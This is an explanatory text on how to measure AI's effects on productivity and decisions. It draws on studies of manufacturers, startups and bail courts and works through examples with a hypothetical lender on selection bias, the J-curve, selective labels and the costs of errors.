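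A study of one production process can show how a technology and a reorganization fit together. In *How Does Information Technology Really Affect Productivity?*, Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2005) compared plants in a single industry, valve manufacturing, that shared a production technology. New computer-enhanced equipment reduced setup, run and inspection times. Plants that adopted it also shifted toward customized valves. The two changes support each other because shorter setups make it cheaper to switch between products.

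Setup time reflects the technology's own effect more closely than profit, which also depends on the new product strategy. The lender could likewise record how long officers take to assess an application and how accurately they rank the risks, along with its annual profit. These records would help show which part of the process AI changed, but they would not solve the selection problem, because both the valve plants and the lender's adopters chose whether to use the new technology.

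### Why adopting both changes proves little

Firms have a reason to adopt complements together, but joint adoption alone doesn't show that practices are complements. In the Canadian survey, for example, workplaces that had recently reorganized were more likely to have above-average computer use, but this could be true even if neither change made the other more valuable. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, explain that firms differ in ways researchers don't observe, and that some of these differences affect the returns to several practices at once. These differences may lead a firm to adopt two practices together even when they aren't complements.

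Comparing the performance of firms with neither, one or both practices does not necessarily show whether the practices are complementary. Suppose the lender's branches chose which changes to make, and that AI adds 1 point to profits and reorganization adds 2, whether or not a branch makes the other change. Making both changes should then raise a branch's profits from 100 to 103. But suppose also that every branch that made both changes has an exceptional manager, who would add 6 points anyway. The lender observes average profits of 100, 101, 102 and 109, as in the earlier table, and calculates an interaction of 6 when the true one is zero. The patterns of adoption and profits both suggest complementarity, but their agreement is weak evidence because the managers produced both.

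The bias can also go the other way. If failing branches adopt both changes as a rescue plan, their low profits may hide a real interaction. Athey and Stern show that the direction of the bias depends on whether the practices are complements and on how the unobserved returns to them are correlated. They also show that several tests can be wrong in the same direction, so running more tests is not always reassuring.

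Dostie and Jayaraman also tested for complementarity, again using changes within workplaces. They looked at eight kinds of reorganization, including decentralization, outsourcing and closer integration of departments, and found little evidence that any of them made computers more productive. The only consistent exception was removing layers of management. As with their main result, the estimates capture only short-run effects. The same kind of reorganization may also have meant different things in different industries, although they found no clear pattern of complementarity when they grouped the eight kinds or analyzed industries separately.

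The lender needs to vary AI and the reorganization independently. It could randomly assign its branches to four groups that get neither change, AI alone, reorganization alone, or both. Exceptional managers would then be equally common in each group on average, so the lender could compare the groups' average profits to estimate the effect of each change and the interaction between them.

Such a trial must be large, because the estimated interaction combines the random errors of four averages. If N branches are split equally among the four groups and the standard deviation of branch profit is s, the standard error of the interaction is 4s/√N. This is twice the standard error of AI's average effect across the two ways of working, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many branches as detecting an average effect of the same size. If s is 10 points, 400 branches give a standard error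 of 2. An estimated interaction of 6 would then have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 10.

A trial that randomizes only AI is cheaper, but its result depends on how the branches work. In the example with true complements, it would find an effect of 1 point in branches that keep the committee and 7 in branches that have already reorganized. If the lender also gives the AI group new approval rules while the control group keeps the committee, the trial measures the combined effect of both changes, which is 9 points. If branches with AI may reorganize when they choose, the trial measures the effect of offering AI, including the effect of any reorganization that follows. This last effect is the relevant one for a government considering a subsidy, if the firms it subsidizes would respond the same way.

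When nobody can randomize, Athey and Stern propose estimating productivity and the adoption of each practice in one system of equations. Klein (2007), in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*, describes the most important requirement as a separate instrument for each practice. For the lender, a regional discount might shift the adoption of AI, while a change in state rules might force some branches to replace their committees. Both would have to be unrelated to how much the branches stood to gain. The discount alone could show what AI did for the branches that bought it, but not what it would have done if they had also changed how they approve loans.

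## Allowing for delay and reorganization in AI studies

Reorganization takes time, so a study's result can depend on when the researchers carry it out. The same AI tool may appear to harm a firm in the first year of use and help it in the fourth. The best-known theory of this delay is the productivity J-curve, from a 2021 paper by the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three economists found evidence of the pattern among public American companies that invested in software and research.

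### Why measured productivity falls and then overshoots

Productivity is output divided by inputs. When a firm adopts a technology with many uses, its staff spend part of their time cleaning data, learning new skills and rewriting procedures. The accounts record their wages as an input but leave out the new procedures, which are an asset the staff have produced, so measured productivity falls. Later the procedures help the firm produce more. The accounts record the extra output but don't count the procedures as an input, so measured productivity is then too high.

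Suppose the lender normally uses 100 units of staff time and equipment a year to produce 100 units of lending. In each of its first two years with AI, it diverts 10 units to building new procedures. Each unit invested adds 0.2 units of lending in every later year, and for simplicity the procedures never go out of date.

| Year | Units invested | Lending | Measured productivity | Output including new procedures | Inputs including use of procedures |
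|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 92 | 0.92 | 102 | 102 |
| 3 | 0 | 104 | 1.04 | 104 | 104 |
| 4 | 0 | 104 | 1.04 | 104 | 104 |

The last two columns are equal in every year, so correctly measured productivity never changes. An evaluation in year 2 would still show a loss of 8 percent, and one in year 4 would show a gain of 4 percent. Neither result is enough to tell whether the project's total gains exceed its losses. The lender gives up 18 units of lending in the first two years and gains 4 a year afterwards, so it doesn't recover the loss until year 7.

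The dip can also be a real loss. If loan officers misread the tool's risk estimates while learning to use it, the lender loses output without building anything, and better accounting would not remove that loss.

### What would refute the theory

Managers can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result. Good investments and bad tools can both cause early losses, so an early loss alone is not evidence that gains will follow. The theory becomes testable once someone says in advance how large the gains will be and when they will arrive. The lender could predict that in year 4, branches randomly chosen to get the tool will produce at least 2 percent more than the others. If the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely below 2 percent, the prediction has failed. Moving the deadline to year 6 after that would make the theory untestable again.

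Records of the investment allow an earlier test. If output fell by 10 percent but staff spent almost no time on training or new procedures, the lender was not building an asset. Branches that invested more should also lose more at first and gain more later. If branches that did not invest recover just as well, the recovery probably has another cause. The comparison has to include branches that gave up on the tool, because otherwise it covers only the successes.

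### AI in American factories

McElheran and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, one of the theory's originators, ran the largest test of the J-curve for AI. They worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about AI use in 2017 and 2021. The 2017 data cover about 55,000 firms, and the 2021 data about 28,500 plants. The surveys predate ChatGPT and mostly concern tools such as machine vision and systems that predict when equipment will fail.

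The 2021 survey asked whether plants used AI in any of six functions, such as quality control and sales forecasting, and which AI technologies they used. The researchers combined the answers into an index. About 23 percent of plants used AI.

Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on the index of AI use had about 10 percent more value added, before the researchers controlled for size and industry. With those controls, the difference nearly vanished, largely because big plants produce more and also use more AI. After further controls, including management practices and capital, plants with more AI were 1.3 percent less productive.

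The researchers used an instrumental variable to account for traits they could not observe. The survey asked managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, and about 12 percent named a lack of AI expertise. The instrument is whether a manager did not name it. Plants whose managers did not name it had an AI index 0.083 standard deviations higher than the others and about 6 percent less output per worker. Dividing the difference in log output per worker by the difference in the AI index gives −0.064 / 0.083 = −0.77, or a loss of 54 percent of output per worker for each standard deviation of AI use. The estimated loss in productivity after accounting for capital is 44 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 65 percent.

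This estimate depends on the assumption that the managers' answers are related to productivity only through AI. Dividing by 0.083 multiplies any error by 12, so a productivity gap of just 1 percent with some other cause would look like an 11 percent loss from AI. For example, managers who have never considered AI have no reason to complain about a lack of AI expertise, so plants that don't name this problem may be less ambitious. McElheran and colleagues address the opposite concern, that plants without AI expertise are badly run in general, by pointing out that those plants were more productive. But we would also see this if the less ambitious plants were the ones that didn't name the problem.

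They also looked at single-plant firms and workshops that make small custom orders, two groups in which the answer did not predict AI use. If the instrument is valid, the answer should not predict output in these groups either, and they found no significant relationship. But the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly −6.5 to 5 percent for the single-plant firms and −8 to 4 percent for the workshops. Both include the 6 percent gap found in the full sample, so the test could easily have missed a problem.

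Even if the instrument is valid, the 44 percent applies only to plants whose AI use depended on whether their managers saw a lack of expertise. These make up about 3 percent of the sample, and McElheran and colleagues do not consider them typical. When the researchers compared firms with their own past, each additional standard deviation of AI use in 2017 was associated with a fall of about 2 percent in value added since 2012. Errors in measuring AI use may make this figure too small.

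The evidence that a loss occurred is therefore stronger than the evidence for how large it was. The usual selection problem also strengthens the case for a loss, since good firms tend to adopt more AI, which would make AI look better than it is. However, plants with lower output per worker in 2019 used somewhat more AI in 2021, though this relationship was significant only at the 10 percent level. Some struggling plants may have adopted AI to improve their performance.

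McElheran and colleagues argue that the losses reflect real disruption as well as mismeasurement. According to their instrumental-variable estimates, AI use increased stocks of half-finished goods, raised the number of industrial robots by about 50 percent and cut employment by about 43 percent. We might expect these changes in factories that are rebuilding their production lines. But these estimates rely on the same instrument as the productivity estimate, so they do not independently confirm the productivity loss.

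Older firms did worse. When firms were compared with their own past, the coefficients imply that a five-year-old firm gained about 3 percent from a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use, while a 25-year-old firm lost about 2 percent, with a break-even age of around 13. Firms that aimed to grow through new products and markets also lost less.

The researchers attribute the productivity loss at older plants to their having more working habits to disrupt. At plants at least 25 years old, AI use appeared to reduce structured management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line workers. Using an earlier estimate of how these practices affect productivity, they calculated that the decline explained about half of the loss at old plants. They got this share by dividing the 32 percent loss they attributed to the decline by the total loss of 68 percent. In logarithms, which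 allow successive losses to be added, the share is closer to a third.

The later gains are small. Firms with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 had about 0.8 percent more employment growth by 2021, 0.5 percent more revenue growth and 0.3 percent more growth in output per worker. The same difference in AI use was associated with a 2.6 percent fall in sales between 2012 and 2017. The average firm therefore recovered less than a fifth of its lost sales in the next four years, whereas the theory predicts that later gains will exceed the earlier losses. McElheran and colleagues say they can't determine when the net return becomes positive.

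Even this recovery may partly reflect which firms survived, because the growth figures leave out firms that had disappeared by 2021. Suppose AI has no effect on growth, and that of 100 adopters, 50 would grow by 10 percent and 50 would shrink by 10 percent. If early losses drive 8 of the shrinking firms out of business, the remaining 92 grow by about 0.9 percent on average. That is as large as the employment effect in the study, although no firm has grown faster. The researchers could check this by including firms that closed, which can be scored as −200 percent on their growth measure. They acknowledge that selection probably still inflates the long-run estimates.

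### AI hiring and organization capital

More recent data suggest that gains have begun to appear. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measured firms' investment in AI by their employment of people with AI skills, from machine learning to generative AI and agents. AI investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade.

Babina and colleagues attribute the gains to organization capital, which they define as durable, firm-specific knowledge that staff acquire by doing the work and that makes production more efficient. They measured it from workers' job descriptions and found that the productivity gains came from AI-skilled jobs that build this knowledge. If the measure is accurate, it fills a gap left by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, who, in studying computers, had to infer most of the hidden investment from unusually high returns.

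The timing fits the J-curve, but it also fits the simpler explanation that AI improved. To distinguish them, we would need to compare firms that invested at different times. Under the J-curve, gains depend on how long ago a firm invested, so a firm that started in 2024 should still be in the dip when one that started in 2018 is well past it. If better technology is responsible, both should gain at about the same time, and the newer adopter might have no dip.

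Selection could also produce the result. Fast-growing firms can afford AI specialists, and well-run firms may be more likely to give them jobs that involve improving how the firm works. The distinction between jobs that build organization capital and those that don't may then reflect differences in how well firms are run. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) cites French research by Calvino and Fontanelli, who found that AI users were more productive mainly because productive firms adopted AI, except among firms that developed AI in-house. These firms resemble those that hire AI specialists, so the exception offers Babina and colleagues some support, although firms able to develop their own AI may be unusual in other ways.

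### Teaching startups to reorganize

An experiment can avoid these selection problems by randomizing the reorganization itself. Such experiments are worth running because human bottlenecks can weaken the gains from AI, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found for software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran a trial with 515 startups to find out whether firms fail to benefit from AI because they don't know where to use it. The startups were in an online training program organized by the business school INSEAD.

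All the startups had access to the same advanced models, about $25,000 in credits for these and other software, and weekly technical training. The two groups differed in their weekly one-hour workshops. The 260 control firms studied standard topics in entrepreneurship, such as how to define a target customer and test an idea. The 255 treated firms studied how other startups had reorganized their work around AI, with diagrams of the work before and after.

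Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes four of these cases. At Gamma, which makes presentation software, AI let one product manager release features that had required a team. Ryz Labs built three versions of a product at once, tested the best one with a user and rebuilt it during the call. FazeShift automated an eight-step process for collecting payments and left only the exceptions to people. Ranger first tested customers' software by hand, then automated the routine steps, which postponed its need for outside capital.

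The treated firms found 44 percent more uses for AI, an average of 8.8 compared with 6.1, especially in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks. The increase came from internal work such as building products, while the number of external tasks, such as meeting investors, did not change. Treated firms were also 11 percentage points, or 18 percent, more likely to acquire paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. The gains in revenue and investment were largest at the 90th percentile and above. Treated firms said they needed 39.5 percent less outside capital, and their demand for labor was unchanged.

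These gains appeared within about ten weeks, with no sign of an initial dip. This is consistent with the better results for young firms in the factory data, since startups with a median team of four have few established procedures to disrupt. For the same reason, the result may not carry over to a bank with thousands of employees.

The trial randomized whether startups were taught and encouraged to reorganize. Both groups had AI, so the trial can't show how much AI is worth compared with no AI. Its result corresponds to the gain from reorganizing with AI already in place in the lender's earlier table (101 to 109), not the gain from AI alone (100 to 101). The trial also can't test whether AI and reorganization are complements, because no startups without AI were taught to reorganize.

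Kim and colleagues also conclude that AI itself improves firm performance. They use the random assignment as an instrument and estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26 percent. This estimate assumes that the workshops affected revenue only by increasing the number of uses. But founders who learned to test several prototypes at once, or to sell a service before automating it, might have earned more even if they had found no new uses for AI. The control firms were taught other material in the same hours, so the results compare two kinds of training. The safest conclusion is that startups that already have AI and technical training benefit more from lessons on reorganizing around AI than from standard lessons in entrepreneurship.

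A few firms could account for much of the difference in revenue. Suppose the control firms earned an average of $10,000. For the treated firms to average 1.9 times as much, they would need about $2.3 million more in total, which three firms could supply by earning an extra $765,000 each. Random assignment could easily put three exceptional startups in the same group.

The results by percentile are less sensitive to outliers. Two or three would barely move the 90th percentile, because about 25 treated firms lie above it. The 95th is more sensitive, with about 13 firms above it. Still, a higher 90th percentile doesn't show that AI helped the most promising firms most, because the firms at the top might have been in the middle without the workshops. Startups that were further ahead at the beginning did not gain noticeably more.

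The registration of the trial, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), gives another reason to put less weight on revenue. The researchers named three primary outcomes in advance: the number of AI uses, an index of progress that includes having customers, and survival after six months. Revenue and demand for capital were secondary. The researchers also planned to cap extreme financial figures at the 90th and 95th percentiles, which limits the influence of outliers but may hide part of a real gain at the top. The working paper appeared in March 2026, before six months had passed. The registration lists 585 enrolled ventures, 70 more than the final sample. This difference would bias the results if different kinds of firms left each group, but Buteau reports in *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that only 1.6 percent dropped out during the study, at similar rates in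 both groups.

Most of the data came from weekly reports by the founders. Two reviewers checked whether each reported use of AI was valid and new, but founders could still have exaggerated their revenue, especially in a program where they competed for funding. Random assignment makes exaggeration equally common in both groups at the start, but the workshops could still have changed how founders reported. Founders who spent weeks hearing AI success stories may have been keener to report one of their own. Bank or payment records would show whether the reported revenue was accurate. The blogger thinkingaides also notes in *The Mapping Problem* that the study counted completed tasks without measuring their quality or error rates.

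The lower demand for capital is the hardest result to interpret. Demand was measured as the amount founders planned to raise, which fell by about $220,000. They may have needed less because AI had reduced their costs. But treated founders had also learned from the Ranger case that a startup can postpone raising money, so some may have planned to raise less because of that advice, even if their costs had not changed.

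## Scoring decisions when only some outcomes are seen

Wages, output and revenue are indirect evidence about decisions. Scoring the decisions themselves is more direct, but it requires knowing what would have happened if the decision maker had chosen differently. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. The organization's own choices therefore determine which outcomes appear in the data, which is known as the selective labels problem.

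Selective labels can make a harmful model look accurate. Suppose 100 new restaurants apply to the lender. The officers visit all of them and lend to the 20 that seem well run, one of which defaults. Nobody records what the officers saw, so a model trained on past loans predicts that 5 percent of new restaurants will default and recommends lending to all of them. If 32 of the other 80 would have defaulted, following the model would raise the default rate from 5 to 33 percent. Testing the model on more of the lender's past loans would not reveal the problem, because the officers chose those borrowers in the same way.

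In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) separate three questions: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they see its advice. The answer can be yes to one question and no to the next. Even on the first question, a poor tool can look good by the wrong measure, such as overall accuracy. If fewer than 5 percent of defendants reoffend, a model that predicts that nobody will reoffend is right more than 95 percent of the time.

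### Lenient and strict judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges despite the missing outcomes, using data on arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges made a release decision in about 758,000 of these cases, according to *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024). Kleinberg and colleagues trained the algorithm on released defendants to predict failure to appear in court, which they called "crime" for short.

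The comparison relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random within one courtroom and shift, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose each group hears 1,000 cases. The lenient judges release 900 defendants, of whom 150 miss court, and the strict judges release 800, of whom 120 miss court. The analyst uses the algorithm to pick the 100 riskiest of the 900 defendants the lenient judges released. The records show how many of these 100 missed court, because all of them were released. If 55 did, detaining all 100 would have left 800 people released, of whom 95 missed court, compared with 120 for the strict judges at the same release rate. The algorithm would have chosen the extra detentions better than the strict judges did, and the analyst has not had to guess any outcomes.

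This method can test only rules that are stricter than the lenient judges, so it can't test a rule that releases people whom even those judges detain. The study's best-known results come from simulating such a rule, which ranks all defendants by predicted risk. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in jailing, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. The simulation fills in the missing outcomes for people the judges had detained by using released defendants with similar records. The estimates will be too optimistic if judges detained people for good reasons that nobody recorded, as the loan officers did when they turned down badly run restaurants.

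Comparing lenient and strict judges avoids that assumption but requires others. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a method with weaker requirements. Rambachan explains that pooling all judges' decisions assumes that they have the same preferences and equally good private information, and that their preferences don't depend on the defendant's characteristics. If lenient judges are instead lenient because they are good at recognizing in the courtroom who will return to court, the 900 people they release are unusually safe, and the analyst would credit the algorithm with the judges' skill.

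Even if every assumption holds, the 24.7 percent is a forecast of what would happen if a rule replaced the judges. Nobody gave the predictions to a judge and observed the result. A court would normally offer them as advice, which judges can ignore or follow for reasons other than accuracy. In Kentucky, Albright (2024) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases, apparently because they protected judges from blame if something went wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions. In New York, a 2019 reform also changed the conditions under which judges can set bail.

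### When judges have other goals

A judge may also disagree with the algorithm on purpose. Releasing a risky 19-year-old to keep him in school is a mistake only if missed court dates are all that matter. Likewise, a loan officer may approve a risky loan to a bakery because its owner keeps large deposits at the bank.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly answered this objection by scoring the algorithm on other goals. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. But this covers only goals measured in the data, which do not include keeping a teenager in school.

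Rambachan asked whether any combination of goals and private information could explain a judge's choices. Without further restrictions, some combination always can, because a judge could have a different preference about every type of defendant. Testing this therefore requires an assumption about which characteristics affect the judge's preferences. For example, the analyst might assume that race and age can affect how much a judge minds detaining someone, while a criminal record matters only as a sign of risk.

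Among defendants of the same race and age, a judge who predicts accurately then releases everyone whose risk is below a single cut-off and detains the rest. So no group of released defendants can have a higher average risk than any group of detained ones. This holds even if the judge has private information, because the judge takes it into account before applying the cut-off.

The risk of the detained group is unknown, but the near-random assignment of cases puts a limit on it. Take defendants with similar recorded risk:

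1. Lenient judges release 90 of every 100, and 18 miss court. Even if the other 10 would all have missed court, the total is at most 28.
2. A strict judge, who sees similar defendants, releases 60 of every 100, and 10 miss court.
3. At most 18 of the 40 people this judge detains would therefore have missed court, or 45 percent.

Suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants of the same race and age with worse records, and half of them miss court. The judge has ranked the two groups in the wrong order. Detaining some of the second group instead of the first would reduce missed court dates without jailing more people.

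Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, who had together heard about 243,000. After correcting for the number of judges tested, they found that five to eight of the judges (20 to 32 percent) made systematic prediction mistakes, depending on which characteristics could affect preferences. The clearest mistakes came from distinguishing too little between defendants with very low and very high predicted risk. These figures are minimums, because a judge passes the test if any permitted combination of goals and private information could explain the decisions.

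A judge can also fail the test without making a prediction mistake if the assumption about preferences is wrong. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances that the judge learns about in court. If these make a defendant more likely to miss court but also make detention seem more harmful, the judge may knowingly release a riskier person.

The findings support replacing judges in some decisions more strongly than in all of them. In the 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan estimated how automation would affect social welfare, measured by missed court dates and detentions. These estimates are also forecasts, and they assume the least favorable outcomes consistent with the data. Automating only the decisions at the extremes of risk, where judges made systematic mistakes, would do at least as well as the judges and up to 20 percent better. Automating every decision would do up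 to 25 percent worse than the judges under some ways of weighing missed court dates against detentions.

### Randomizing who sees the recommendation

An organization can find out whether advice improves decisions by randomizing whether the decision maker sees it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that this design measures the change in total errors even though many of the errors cannot be observed.

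Suppose a lender randomizes, for each application, whether the loan officer sees the AI recommendation. These applicants are riskier than those in the earlier examples. Per 1,000 applicants, officers without the recommendation approve 700, of whom 140 default. Officers with it approve 720, of whom 130 default.

A lender can err by granting a loan to someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid, but it can count only the first kind of error. Let g be the number of good applicants per 1,000, meaning those who would repay a loan. Because applicants were assigned to the two groups at random, g is the same in both, apart from sampling error. In each group, the number of good applicants refused per 1,000 is g minus the number of good applicants approved.

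| Per 1,000 applicants | Officers alone | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad loans granted | 140 | 130 | −10 |
| Good loans granted | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| Good applicants refused | g − 560 | g − 590 | −30 |
| Total errors | g − 420 | g − 460 | −40 |

The unknown g cancels when we subtract one column from the other. AI reduces bad loans by 10 and wrongful refusals by 30, so it prevents 40 errors per 1,000 applicants.

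The total number of errors remains unknown. At least 590 applicants must be good, since that many repaid in the AI group. At most 860 can be, since officers alone approved 560 good applicants and refused 300 people in total. Officers alone therefore make between 170 and 440 errors, and officers with AI make between 130 and 400. The lender can't tell how good its officers are at their jobs, but it can tell that they make 40 fewer errors with the tool, because the difference is the same however many applicants are good.

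An actual trial would also have sampling error. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 103 fewer errors per 1,000 to 23 more. With 10,000 in each group, it would run from about 60 fewer to 20 fewer.

The cancellation also requires that the recommendation affect repayment only through the decision to grant or refuse. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this single-blinding, because in their trial the defendant doesn't know whether the judge saw a recommendation. A lender could easily violate this condition. If officers who see a high risk score approve the loan but charge more interest or check on the borrower every month, the score changes who repays, and g is no longer the same in both groups.

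Seeing the recommendation in one case must also not affect decisions in others. If officers apply what they learn from the tool to applications without a recommendation, the two groups become more alike and the trial understates the benefit. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how behavior changes over repeated use.

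### The trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge either requires cash bail or accepts a signature bond, which lets the person go without a deposit. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The scores are based on nine facts about the person's age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond. The judge saw the assessment only in randomly selected cases.

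The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision matched it 70 percent of the time. Seeing it raised the match to 76 percent. The share of people who had to post cash bail hardly changed, at 25 percent without the recommendation and 26 percent with it.

The recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate for any of the three outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise, but a rough calculation from the sample size, ignoring their adjustments for case characteristics, gives a margin of error of 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on the outcome. An improvement of two or three points could therefore have gone undetected. The data are interim and cover only about 40 percent of the trial's cases, so Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of the method. An earlier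 analysis of the same trial found no sign that recommendations in one case affected decisions in the next, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the researchers who did it acknowledged their test might be too weak to detect such an effect.

The recommendation may help in some cases even if it does not help on average. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the best policy was to show it only when all three scores were high. Even this policy would have reduced the error rate for new crimes by only about 1 percentage point.

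No group in the trial had its bail decided by the formula alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have compared with the judge. For example, in 195 of the 943 cases where the judge saw no recommendation, the judge accepted a signature bond but the formula recommended cash bail. The records show what these people did. If 20 percent of them missed court, the formula was wrong about 156 people and the judge about 39, a difference of 117. In another 89 cases, the judge required cash bail but the formula recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what these people would have done without cash bail. The formula may have been right about all of them or none, so it would have made between 28 and 206 more errors than the judge.

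The researchers calculated more refined ranges by also using case characteristics and the other half of the trial. They found that the formula alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, especially on non-white arrestees. For violent crime, the formula's total error rate was also clearly higher than the judge's. Violent crime occurs in only about 5 percent of cases, so almost none of the people who have to post extra bail because of the formula would have committed a violent crime.

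They also gave the same facts about each person to Llama 3, an open-source language model that is now well out of date, and asked it to choose. It too was harsher than the judge and made more errors.

The New York simulation, in which an algorithm did much better than judges, tested a different tool and made a different comparison, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with these results. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on New York cases and compared it with judges at the same jailing rate or the same crime rate. The Dane County formula recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the judge required it in about 25 percent. A rule that imposes bail much more often will usually impose more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks people by risk as well as the judge does. The formula's poor result may partly reflect where officials set the cut-off, and a more lenient one might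 have done better.

### How much each error costs

Adding up errors treats a bad loan and a wrongful refusal as equally serious, which they rarely are. Let c be the cost of refusing a good applicant, relative to a cost of 1 for granting a bad loan. The change in the total cost of errors is then

change in bad loans granted + c × change in good applicants refused

For the tool in the table, this is −10 − 30c. That is negative for any c, so everyone who cares about these two errors should prefer the tool.

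Usually one kind of error falls and the other rises. Suppose a more cautious tool leads officers to approve only 640 applicants, of whom 110 default. Compared with officers alone, there are 30 fewer bad loans but 30 more wrongful refusals, because good loans fall from 560 to 530. If a bad loan has a cost of 1 and a wrongful refusal has a cost of c, the total cost changes by −30 + 30c. The tool is an improvement if c is below 1 and harmful if c is above 1.

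The lender loses $5,000 on each default. If it earns $1,000 on each good loan, c is 0.2, and the cautious tool prevents $150,000 in default losses but gives up $30,000 in profit. A government that guarantees small-business loans to create jobs might consider a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a default, in which case c is 2 and the same tool makes decisions worse.

The default rate would mislead both of them. It is 17 percent with the cautious tool and 18 percent with the first one, so the cautious tool looks slightly better. But at equal weights, the first tool prevents 40 errors and the cautious tool prevents none.

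In the Dane County trial, c is how bad unnecessary cash bail is relative to a missed court date or a new crime after a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested values from 0.01 to 100. When the outcome was a missed court date, the evidence favored the judge over the formula if c was at least 1.63. When it was a violent crime, the evidence favored the judge if c was at least 0.35. Below those values the comparison was inconclusive, and it never favored the formula. For someone who considers a violent crime ten times as bad as unnecessary bail, c is 0.1, and the trial doesn't settle whether the judge or the formula is better.

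The New York results depend on these weights too. Rambachan and Ludwig compared a statistical rule with the judges who made prediction mistakes, again using the least favorable outcomes consistent with the data. The rule did better at most of the weights they considered for unnecessary detention, but at weights between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale, it did no better or did worse.

No experiment can determine c, because it reflects how much someone minds each kind of error. An analyst who chooses c after seeing the results can often pick a value that gives the verdict they want, so the lender should set it before the trial begins. If its managers can't agree on one number, they can report the value at which the verdict changes. For the cautious tool that value is 1, so managers who put c between 0.1 and 0.5 would all reach the same decision.

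## Testing the advice and the decision maker together

A more accurate forecast does not always lead to better decisions. In Dane County, for example, seeing the risk assessment did not significantly change the judge's error rate. People may ignore good advice or follow wrong advice. They may also change how hard they work. A loan officer who sees a risk score may stop phoning the applicant's suppliers and miss problems that the tool can't detect. Evaluators therefore need to test how well the person and the tool perform together.

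### Three comparisons

In the lender's trial, officers made 40 fewer errors per 1,000 applicants with the tool, but the total number of errors was unknown. Suppose the lender somehow learns that 720 of every 1,000 applicants would repay. It could then calculate that officers make 300 errors per 1,000 applicants without the tool and 260 with it. Suppose the tool would make 240 errors if it decided every application itself.

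| Comparison | Errors per 1,000 | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Officer with AI, officer alone | 260, 300 | Giving staff the tool improves decisions |
| AI alone, officer alone | 240, 300 | Replacing staff with the tool improves decisions |
| Officer with AI, AI alone | 260, 240 | Keeping a person in charge improves decisions |

Here the first two claims are true and the last is false. Vendors of decision aids often report that their AI outperforms experts, which is evidence for replacing staff. A lender that wants to keep its officers needs to know how they perform with the tool. A regulator that requires human review to reduce errors relies on the claim in the last row. A trial can put limits on the last two comparisons even if the AI never decides alone, as Ben-Michael and colleagues showed for Dane County.

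Whether the officers do better than the tool depends on the cases where they disagree. The only options are to grant or refuse, so in each of these cases either the officer or the tool is right. Suppose they disagree about 200 applicants, and the tool is right about 130 and the officer about 70. Each time an officer switches to the tool's answer, the switch either fixes an error or creates one. If the officers' errors fell from 300 to 260, they might have fixed 75 and created 35.

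If officers switch in a random share s of the disagreements, they make 300 − 60s errors on average. Switching half the time gives 270 errors, and switching every time gives 240, the same as the tool alone. Officers who can't tell good advice from bad will therefore do no better on average than the tool. If they could always tell, they would fix all 130 errors, create none and end up with 170. The health workers in Kano were only slightly better than chance at recognizing helpful recommendations, so they had little of the skill a person needs to do better with AI than either would alone.

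### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Overruling a tool makes sense if the person knows something the tool doesn't, as a hiring manager might after interviewing applicants. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) examined whether managers at 15 firms overruled a test for good reasons. The firms were filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call center work. Applicants completed an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

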